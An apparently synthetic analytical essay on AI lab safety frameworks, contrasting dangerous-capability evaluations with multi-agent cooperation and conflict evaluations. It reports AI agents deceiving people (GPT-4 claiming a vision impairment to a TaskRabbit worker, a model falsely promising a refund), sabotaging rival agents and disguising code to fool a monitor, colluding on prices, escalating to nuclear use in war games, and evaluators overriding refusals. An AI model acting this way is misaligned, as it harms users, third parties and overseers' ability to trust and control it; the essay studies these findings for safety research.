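# Why dangerous-capability evaluations entered AI lab safety frameworks and cooperation evaluations did not

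## The two kinds of evaluation and what it means for a framework to adopt one

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before they release it. Many of the tests measure how useful the model is, for instance at writing software. Others check for dangerous capabilities. Several companies have published a *safety framework*, a policy that ties the results of these danger tests to decisions about training and releasing models. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates the first version of its framework to September 2023. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also lists frameworks from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

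The tests behind these frameworks mainly measure whether a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems, or automate AI research. Researchers also study how AI agents treat one another. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. As people use more agents, those with different instructions will meet in the same codebase or the same market, where they may cooperate, fight, or team up against someone else. Researchers have tests for this behavior, but no major developer appears to have made a safeguard depend on the results.

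### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked between June and August 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory, with nobody to teach them. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. The pooled estimate was that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models of mid-2025 probably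 helped a little but may not have helped at all.

A trial like this is a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, a test of the most a model can do in an area where that ability could cause severe harm. The researchers used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, because with the filters on, the trial would have measured the filters instead of the full extent of what the models could do.

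Evaluators call the work of getting the most out of a model *elicitation*. It can involve better tools, better-worded instructions, or extra training for the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in an early test and 71% after other researchers gave it better tools. With several attempts, it exploited all of them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar problem when people use models. On biology tasks done at a computer, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without, yet models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not using all of the models' ability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test of ability can only set a lower bound on what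 a model can do, since a model that fails a task may succeed with better elicitation.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of the other kind. Researchers at the company set three copies of the same model to work on one backend, the server-side part of a piece of software. Each copy was told to rewrite it in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours, and sorted them by outcome: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, the agents agreed to a truce, or the fight continued. The mix of outcomes varied greatly between models, and one model reached a truce in 98% of its runs.

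This is a *cooperation evaluation*, a test of how a model behaves toward other agents whose goals only partly match its own. It is also a *conflict evaluation*, the kind of cooperation evaluation that tests for escalation, sabotage, threats or failed bargaining. It measures *propensity*, which is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. All of the models sabotaged their rivals, so all of them were able to, but they differed in whether they found a way to stop.

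The usual elicitation would ruin a cooperation test. An agent ordered to beat its rivals by any means would only show that it can fight, which was already known. The evaluator has to build a situation realistic enough to bring out the agent's ordinary behavior. Even then, Barnett and Thiergart point out that good behavior proves little, because a capable model may recognize the test and act differently elsewhere, although bad behavior does demonstrate a bad tendency. They think misuse is easier to assess, at least in principle, because the evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do.

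### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents can go wrong in ways other than fighting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a widely used vocabulary for multi-agent failures. The report, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on the subject, sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

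*Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together well. In one experiment, a model trained on American driving rules moves right to let an ambulance through, a model trained on Indian rules moves left, and together they block the road.

*Conflict* happens when the agents' goals only partly overlap and they end up worse off than they needed to be. More exactly, it is any outcome off the Pareto frontier, the economics term for the set of outcomes in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The endless backend fight is an example, since nobody gets a working backend, and settling on any one of the three languages would have satisfied one agent at no cost to the other two. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is broader than the everyday word. It covers wars and lawsuits, but also a lake that everyone overfishes.

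*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, such as cooperation between competing sellers. When Anthropic's researchers gave agents in a simulated market a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

The term "conflict evaluation" does not quite match this definition of conflict. Hammond and colleagues count overfishing as conflict, though it need not involve threats or sabotage. An agent that locks out both rivals and finishes the job may well fall outside the definition, because the result is on the Pareto frontier if neither rival could now gain except at the winner's expense. Anyone deploying the agents would still want to know about it. Tests of pure miscoordination fall outside the term "cooperation evaluation" because the agents in them share a goal. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and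 at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' incentives and may get worse as the agents become more capable.

### How a test result comes to matter

An alarming test result changes nothing unless the company has already decided how to respond. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers start from a *threat model*, a stated pathway from a model's ability or behavior to a specific harm, which they usually work out with specialists. If the specialists judge, for example, that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops most would-be makers of biological weapons, the developer tests whether the model helps novices in a laboratory instead of giving the model an exam. The framework also needs a *capability threshold*, a described level of ability at which the company must add stronger *safeguards*. Safeguards are measures that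 lower the chance of harm, such as misuse filters, monitoring, and security for the model's weights (the files of numbers a thief would need to run it).

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, pairs its first capability threshold with a plan for models that reach it. The threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For models with that ability, Anthropic plans to keep filters on dangerous requests, control which trusted users are exempt, pay outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and maintain security controls.

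A framework is different from a *system card*, the report that a company publishes on a model's abilities and test results when it releases the model. The framework stays in force from one model to the next and commits the company, more or less firmly, to a course of action. A company can put a new test in a system card without promising to act on the result, or even to run the test again. Anthropic has added a third document, the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It covers all the models that the company has released and some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is justified.

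### Five degrees of adoption

A company can therefore take up a test without taking it up very far. It helps to have a scale:

1. Researchers outside the company publish the test.
2. The company runs the test as research.
3. The company reports the test in a system card.
4. The company names the risk in its framework.
5. Under the framework, a result triggers a safeguard.

The scale measures commitment, not quality. For example, the trial by Hong and colleagues was large and careful, but by itself it is at degree 1.

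Dangerous-capability evaluations have reached degree 5. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on them without human direction, even in many systems with strong defenses. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which required the company to apply stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, so any statement about the framework's wording needs a date.

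Even at degree 5, commitments vary in strength. Some companies prescribe particular safeguards for each threshold, while others promise to reassess the overall risk after safeguards are in place. Anthropic's promises have become more conditional over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally.

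Cooperation evaluations quickly become rarer at higher degrees. There are plenty at degree 1, including the shared-resource games that Hammond and colleagues survey. The backend experiment is degree 2, and so is *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), which was carried out in an Anthropic research program and published in November. It uses four settings in which several people's agents must share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. Degree 3 has few examples, and Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, counted only two in system cards: Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and a set of basic group-ability tests in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. There are almost none at degree 4. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: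 two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None of them is about how agents treat one another.

Why, then, did dangerous-capability evaluations reach degree 5 while cooperation evaluations mostly stopped at degree 3?

### Testing explanations that no company has given

No company appears to have published a reason for leaving cooperation evaluations out of its framework, so any explanation is an inference. Four explanations seem plausible but need testing. Companies may have built their frameworks around people misusing models, so the frameworks cover little of what can go wrong between agents. Cooperation scores may be hard to turn into thresholds that require a safeguard. Governments may have asked for dangerous-capability evaluations but not cooperation evaluations. Or it may be too hard to determine whose model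 is responsible when several agents cause harm together.

One way to test explanations for the difference is to read the companies' written criteria for including a risk. OpenAI has published conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it in its framework. Anthropic commits to explaining in its Risk Reports how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, and it reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. If cooperation evaluations fail a written condition that dangerous-capability evaluations meet, that is evidence for the explanation based on that condition. It is not conclusive, since a company may write its criteria to fit risks it already had in mind.

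The other test is to compare cases. A typical dangerous-capability evaluation involves a human attacker, measures ability and concerns a single model. A typical conflict evaluation differs in all three respects, so comparing the two directly cannot show which difference matters. The test requires a risk that has some features of each, and Anthropic's policy covers two such risks.

The framework includes a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers models that could carry out sabotage without a human attacker. Anthropic recommends that developers weigh evidence that includes whether a model has a propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. A risk can therefore enter a framework even if it involves no attacker and is assessed partly on evidence about propensity, though either might make entry harder.

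Automated research is the other mixed case. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, by which it means at least a doubling of pace. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold took more subjective judgment than it would like. It kept a threshold for automated research anyway, which counts against any explanation based on measurement difficulty alone.

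Both cases come from one company, and they are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming one. They also don't rule out the possibility that cooperation evaluations simply came late. Anthropic had a framework in 2023, well before Hammond and colleagues published their taxonomy in February 2025. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and could have added a threshold for conflict between agents in any of them, but all five came before it published the backend experiment in August. If later revisions still omit such a threshold, lateness will be a much less plausible main reason.

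## How dangerous-capability evaluations came to be written into company frameworks

In March 2023 OpenAI reported an outside group's test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and keep running on its own. Six months later Anthropic published a framework with a threshold for that ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by May 2024, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

### Testing GPT-4 for self-replication

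OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to look for dangers. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. The *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model, says OpenAI chose the fields partly based on the risks of earlier models and what users wanted to do. It also acknowledges that the way OpenAI chose experts probably favored risks that academics and AI firms were already thinking about.

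One of the outside groups was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the organization METR. ARC's researchers put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. They tested whether this program, on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They found it ineffective at these tasks. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment.

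ARC had access only to early versions of the model and could not retrain them. The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that judging it reliably would require more experiments.

Later that year, the group described its methods more fully in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It tested four agents, three running on GPT-4 and one on Claude, on twelve tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was stealing a consenting student's university login with a fake email. The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so that failure would be good evidence that an agent could not replicate. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt to steal the login, an agent running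 on GPT-4 researched a different person with the student's name.

The models that Kinniment and colleagues tested often refused to do what they were asked. An overseer then replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to make a plan, and let it continue. The researchers wanted to measure ability, not inclination, so that the result would hold even if someone stole the model and retrained it to stop refusing. That is a good reason to ignore a model's inclinations when the worry is theft or misuse, but a much weaker one when the worry is how unmodified agents from ordinary companies will treat one another.

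In the system card's section on interactions with other systems, OpenAI also mentioned collusion between algorithms and warned that banks relying on GPT-4 might all make similar decisions and so endanger the financial system. But the experiment it described there was about chemistry. A tester connected GPT-4 to search and purchasing tools and used it to find and buy an alternative to a leukemia drug. OpenAI knew that collusion was a risk before any company had a framework, which makes it less likely that cooperation evaluations were left out simply because nobody had thought of the problem.

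### A proposal for two kinds of test

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) proposed that AI developers routinely run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could cause extreme harm, and "alignment evaluations" to find out whether it had a propensity to do so. The paper was concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption as severe as a war between states. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes.

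"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, weapons acquisition, persuasion, AI development and self-proliferation. Its examples of alignment evaluations include testing whether a model seeks power, resists shutdown, or can be induced to collude with other AI systems against human interests. A test for collusion would be a cooperation evaluation, so one of the proposals that preceded the frameworks included the idea.

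The list did not include conflict between agents. Shevlane and colleagues also excluded "structural risks", those that depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. Many harms from conflict between agents could count as structural risks, since they depend on whose agents meet and what each owner wants. Shevlane and colleagues did cite the possibility that a model might end up operating among other agents as a reason to monitor it after release.

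They also gave capability tests priority in practice. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A developer can apply this rule without knowing anything about the model's propensities. Alignment evaluations then help decide whether such a model is safe to release, and they expected these to be the hardest to build. For example, a model may say that it does not object to being shut down but act differently when it has a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

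Alignment evaluations did have one practical advantage. Capability scores can show competitors how far ahead a company is, so Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers might rely more on alignment results when sharing information with each other.

### The first three frameworks

Shevlane and colleagues urged companies to write internal policies for responding to test results. ARC Evals (later renamed METR) was already advising on how to write them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sought a policy acceptable both to people who favored a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop if accurate tests found a dangerous ability that the company could not yet handle, and would otherwise continue. The group did not think voluntary commitments would be enough, but hoped they would serve as practice for later regulation.

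It gave two examples, biological weapons and self-replication, and matched each ability to the protections it would require. A company whose model could help make biological weapons would need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the weights, and would need monitoring and restrictions on use in place before it deployed the model.

Anthropic had published its policy a week earlier, on September 19, 2023, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. It borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic developed these tasks in consultation with ARC Evals. The policy thus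 set a threshold, with consequences, for a kind of test that had been experimental months earlier.

Anthropic limited the policy to large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes. It left out broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, though it considered them important. It started with biological weapons, consulting biosecurity experts, and admitted that people still disagreed about the threat models. Anthropic also hoped to set an example, writing in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

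In its Preparedness Framework, which took effect on December 18, 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of risk, each with levels from low to critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or below.

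OpenAI divided up the risks this way largely for practical reasons. It could adapt a model to bring out its worst behavior in each field, have specialists write the tests, and design safeguards that would not disrupt everything else. This approach suits cybersecurity and biology better than conflict between AI agents, because both fields have established experts and recognizable dangerous requests. Still, OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and its list of risks as almost certainly incomplete, and it planned to keep looking for risks to add.

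Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a week before a government summit in Seoul (Semafor, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*). *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes how researchers traced the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then identified the minimum ability it would need to play a part. The company called these minimums Critical Capability Levels and set them in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In the first three, its main concern was what people with bad intentions could do with a model. The framework was meant to complement the company's alignment research, so the company still left tests of what models tend to do mostly to researchers.

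A 2024 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described evaluations that the framework drew on. According to Dragan and colleagues, the team tried them on the company's best models, with an emphasis on autonomous agents. The team also worked on measuring how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and collected predictions from expert forecasters. Both would help with early warning, since a pass-or-fail test gives no warning until the model passes.

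### Making the tests usable

A company that promises to act when a model "significantly helps" a weapon maker needs a way to measure that help. Domain experts took the first step by identifying what holds attackers back. To assess GPT-4's weapons risks, OpenAI's testers put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours. But a weapon maker also needs materials and laboratory equipment, so OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough by itself.

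Comparison with a baseline became standard, and novice-uplift trials, such as the virus-building study by Hong and colleagues, made that comparison experimentally. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) mentions that Anthropic used uplift trials on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alongside a public set of biology questions and a test of how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen.

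Cybersecurity was easier to evaluate in one respect, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Public test suites include Cybench and a set of "capture the flag" exercises from Google DeepMind. In these exercises, the evaluator hides text in a system with a security flaw, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. Evaluators can also include tasks of widely varying difficulty, as Shevlane and colleagues recommended, to track models over several generations as they approach a dangerous level of capability.

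Outside evaluators brought methods that the companies could adopt. ARC Evals had public partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *ARC Evals new report*, a post announcing its research. Some of the same people were involved at several stages. Paul Christiano of ARC co-wrote both the self-replication report and the proposal by Shevlane and colleagues, and Anthropic credited him with helping to develop the idea behind its policy. Allan Dafoe co-wrote that proposal and, later, Google DeepMind's announcement. The early frameworks resemble one another partly for this reason, so their agreement about which risks to include is weaker evidence than if each company had reached its list independently.

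### What twelve frameworks have in common

In December 2025 METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the frameworks had capability thresholds, and seven included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. All twelve included some safeguards for deployed models. The table below groups the threat models METR listed for each company.

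| Risk area | Companies, out of 12 | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | OpenAI: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | Amazon: a moderately skilled person could find valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Google DeepMind: the model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
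| Misalignment, loss of control or self-replication | 4 | Magic: the model could support itself through cybercrime and make as many copies as it liked |
| Conflict or collusion between agents | 0 | None |

The count for cyberattacks includes Cohere, which listed malware, and Anthropic, which was then investigating cyber risks without a fixed threshold. Anthropic later rewrote its policy, in February 2026, and Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework in April 2026 with a new category of "tracked" capability levels.

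The closest any of the twelve came to covering cooperation was in OpenAI's second framework, which listed the ability and propensity to undermine safeguards as a research category. This meant that OpenAI wanted more work on the risk but did not yet track it. One of the framework's examples was a model colluding with the other models that oversee it.

OpenAI had tracked self-replication as part of model autonomy in 2023 but later placed it in the same research category, and Anthropic's main threat models no longer included it. It was the first risk ARC had tested, with methods both companies knew well. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. Having a test evidently does not guarantee a risk a lasting place in a framework, so advocates of cooperation evaluations should not expect a good test to be enough.

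xAI's framework is an exception to the emphasis on ability. The company accepts a model for deployment only if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. That is a lenient limit, but it is a numerical limit on a propensity.

### The Astra decision

The best-documented case of a test result changing a company's conduct began in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert judgment.

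OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitored Astra whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could call in a security team to interrupt dangerous activity. The company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its framework required this because models at the critical level must have safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release them.

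OpenAI acted before it knew that Astra had crossed the threshold, which it confirmed only on September 1, after more tests. The threshold's wording also mattered, because OpenAI had made one version of the critical definition much easier to meet. In 2023 that version required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". By 2025 OpenAI had changed this to many well-defended, critical real-world systems.

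OpenAI warned that the safeguards might misclassify customers' legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Some of OpenAI's precautions that summer had other causes besides the evaluation. OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026). But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for strengthening the company's monitoring and containment. The pause on August 7 is easier to attribute to the tests, since it applied to Astra and came a day after OpenAI reached its conclusion.

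### What critics say the tests cannot show

Kinniment and colleagues were among the first to point out the limits of their own tests. They warned that further training might make the same models much more capable, and that their results could not rule out self-replication in the next generation. Companies have responded by building in a margin. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests on versions of a model that the company had trained for a particular misuse, with no safeguards. Anthropic's first policy counted any ability that someone could bring out with less than 1% of the original training cost. According to a critical post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Google DeepMind aimed to leave enough buffer that a model would not reach a critical level between tests, even if effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew sixfold. These margins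 help, but their sizes are judgment calls, and a sudden jump in ability could exceed them.

Other critics doubt that companies will act on bad results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. The Astra pause the following month partly answers this criticism, since OpenAI did restrict its own work. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold and judged whether Astra had met it, so the pause does not answer the objection about independence. ARC Evals had never presented voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. It argued that they were clearly better than none, but worried that the tests might miss real dangers or raise constant false alarms.

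Some dangers also depend on what happens after a model leaves the laboratory. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a model might gain new abilities by using other models as tools, or find a path to harm that nobody had anticipated. They therefore called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. They recommended that developers watch how models behave in use, especially early in deployment, and write new evaluations based on what they see. On this advice, a company that noticed its customers' agents sabotaging one another would have good reason to start testing for it.

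## What cooperation and conflict evaluations have found, and where companies report them

Research on how AI systems treat one another began before any company had a safety framework. In 2020 Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, published a research agenda for what they called cooperative AI. They wanted researchers to work on four abilities: understanding what others want, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions such as rules and reputations. They also warned that an agreement can harm people outside it, as price fixing by sellers harms buyers.

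Dafoe later co-wrote Google DeepMind's announcement of its first framework, which had no threshold for any of this. That company, at least, can't have left the subject out because it was unaware of it.

### From party games to nuclear crises

The early tests were games. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, put agents trained by trial and error into small video-game worlds with unfamiliar partners. In one world, apples grow only if an agent stops picking them and cleans a river. Researchers later gave language models similar problems in words. In GovSim, a 2024 test by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, agents share a resource such as a fishery and discuss how much each will take. Most models of the time took too much and lost the resource.

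A 2025 literature search found 32 papers that evaluate language-model agents in groups. Of these, 26 tested for miscoordination and about half for conflict, but only five for collusion. All five used party games such as Avalon and Werewolf. Players in these games are supposed to deceive one another, so a high score shows that a model can conspire, but not that it would do so when doing real work. Few of the 32 papers related to the threat models in company frameworks. Three tested persuasion, one tested autonomy and one tested AI research. GT-HarmBench, a newer test, uses more dangerous situations based on classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

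Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known conflict evaluation of this period in January 2024, testing five models. In each run, eight agents using the same model each governed an imaginary nation for two simulated weeks. Every day the agents chose from actions ranging from opening talks to launching a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tended to escalate, even when the game began without a crisis, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

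Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar test in early 2026 with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model gave in.

A model playing a head of state may be continuing the kind of story the game sets up, and few customers will ask an agent to govern a nuclear-armed country. These simulations are evidence that newer models still escalate in war games, but weaker evidence that agents will escalate at work.

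### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's experiments published in August 2026 used more ordinary settings. The company had seen agents with incompatible instructions clash in real use, and it built the backend experiment to study the problem. In it, three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same software in a different language.

All of the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled the other agents' user accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would classify it as friendly.

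Anthropic counted a run as ended by force when one agent locked the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights. It counted a run as a truce when all the agents agreed, by standing down or in some other way. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, agents left messages apologizing for what they had done, removed their malicious code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in.

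The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and only later let the others back in. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster. An hour-long lockout on a real server could do lasting damage, so an evaluator who cares about harm would also want to count the lockouts.

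Some truces also led agents to give up the work their users had assigned. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers dropped their assignments. In one run, the Rust agent looked for a standard that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win. The owner of the backend would want the fight to end, but a user who had told an agent to use TypeScript might object to ending it this way.

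Another limit is that all three agents in a run were copies of the same model. Anthropic found in other experiments that copies often act alike. For example, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies may therefore find it easier to predict one another and agree than models from different companies would, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Similarity between agents can also make outcomes worse. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, which could happen without any agent being hostile. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

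### Fixing prices without talking

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents acted as sellers with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximize its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so in the simplest version competition drives the price down to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they used it to agree on minimum prices. Without that channel or any other direct way to communicate, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

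Anthropic counts this as collusion. Matching prices alone don't prove it, since fierce competitors also match each other's price cuts. How far the price stays above cost matters more. But if Anthropic is right, companies could not prevent price fixing by forbidding their agents to talk, and a monitor that looked for suspicious messages would find none.

### Trust and teamwork

Other experiments tested whether agents know when to believe one another. In one, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. When the lying rate was higher, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

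In a second test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, and each agent also had information that the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Training a model to be more suspicious would improve its results on the first test, where agents do badly if they believe too easily, but worsen them on the second, where agents do badly if they dismiss a lone dissenter.

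Anthropic also tested how well teams could find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, giving 45 agents a shared forum. The team running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories the separate agents had to search. Excluding those flaws, the two approaches were about equally efficient.

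In a second software test, teams of up to 80 agents built a fantasy game, and all of the resulting games were bad. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes that were never added to the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files, and only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted.

The agents in the software tests and the group decisions had a common goal, so their failures were miscoordination, which a company has a commercial reason to fix. But in the backend and pricing experiments, an agent could do well for its own user at someone else's expense.

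### Competing vending machines

Anthropic's August experiments compared Claude models only with each other. Vending-Bench Arena, a test from Andon Labs, puts models from different developers in the same market.

The Arena is based on a single-agent test described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, managing stock and prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. It starts with $500 and is judged only on its final bank balance, according to TechFeed, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. They know that their rivals are AI agents, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs each machine.

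Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 points out a problem with Vending-Bench 2's instructions, which it calls unusually direct. They tell the agent that it is expected to do what it takes to maximize profits, which shifts the test toward measuring what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The Arena can still reveal differences in propensity because models respond differently to the same instruction.

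Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel with its three rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, according to Claude World, an unofficial site. They agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Anthropic reported the price fixing in the model's system card, along with cases in which the model deceived other players, exploited one in a desperate situation, lied to suppliers and told a customer that a refund was coming when it had not sent one. The company advised developers to be more careful than before about telling the model to maximize one narrow measure of success.

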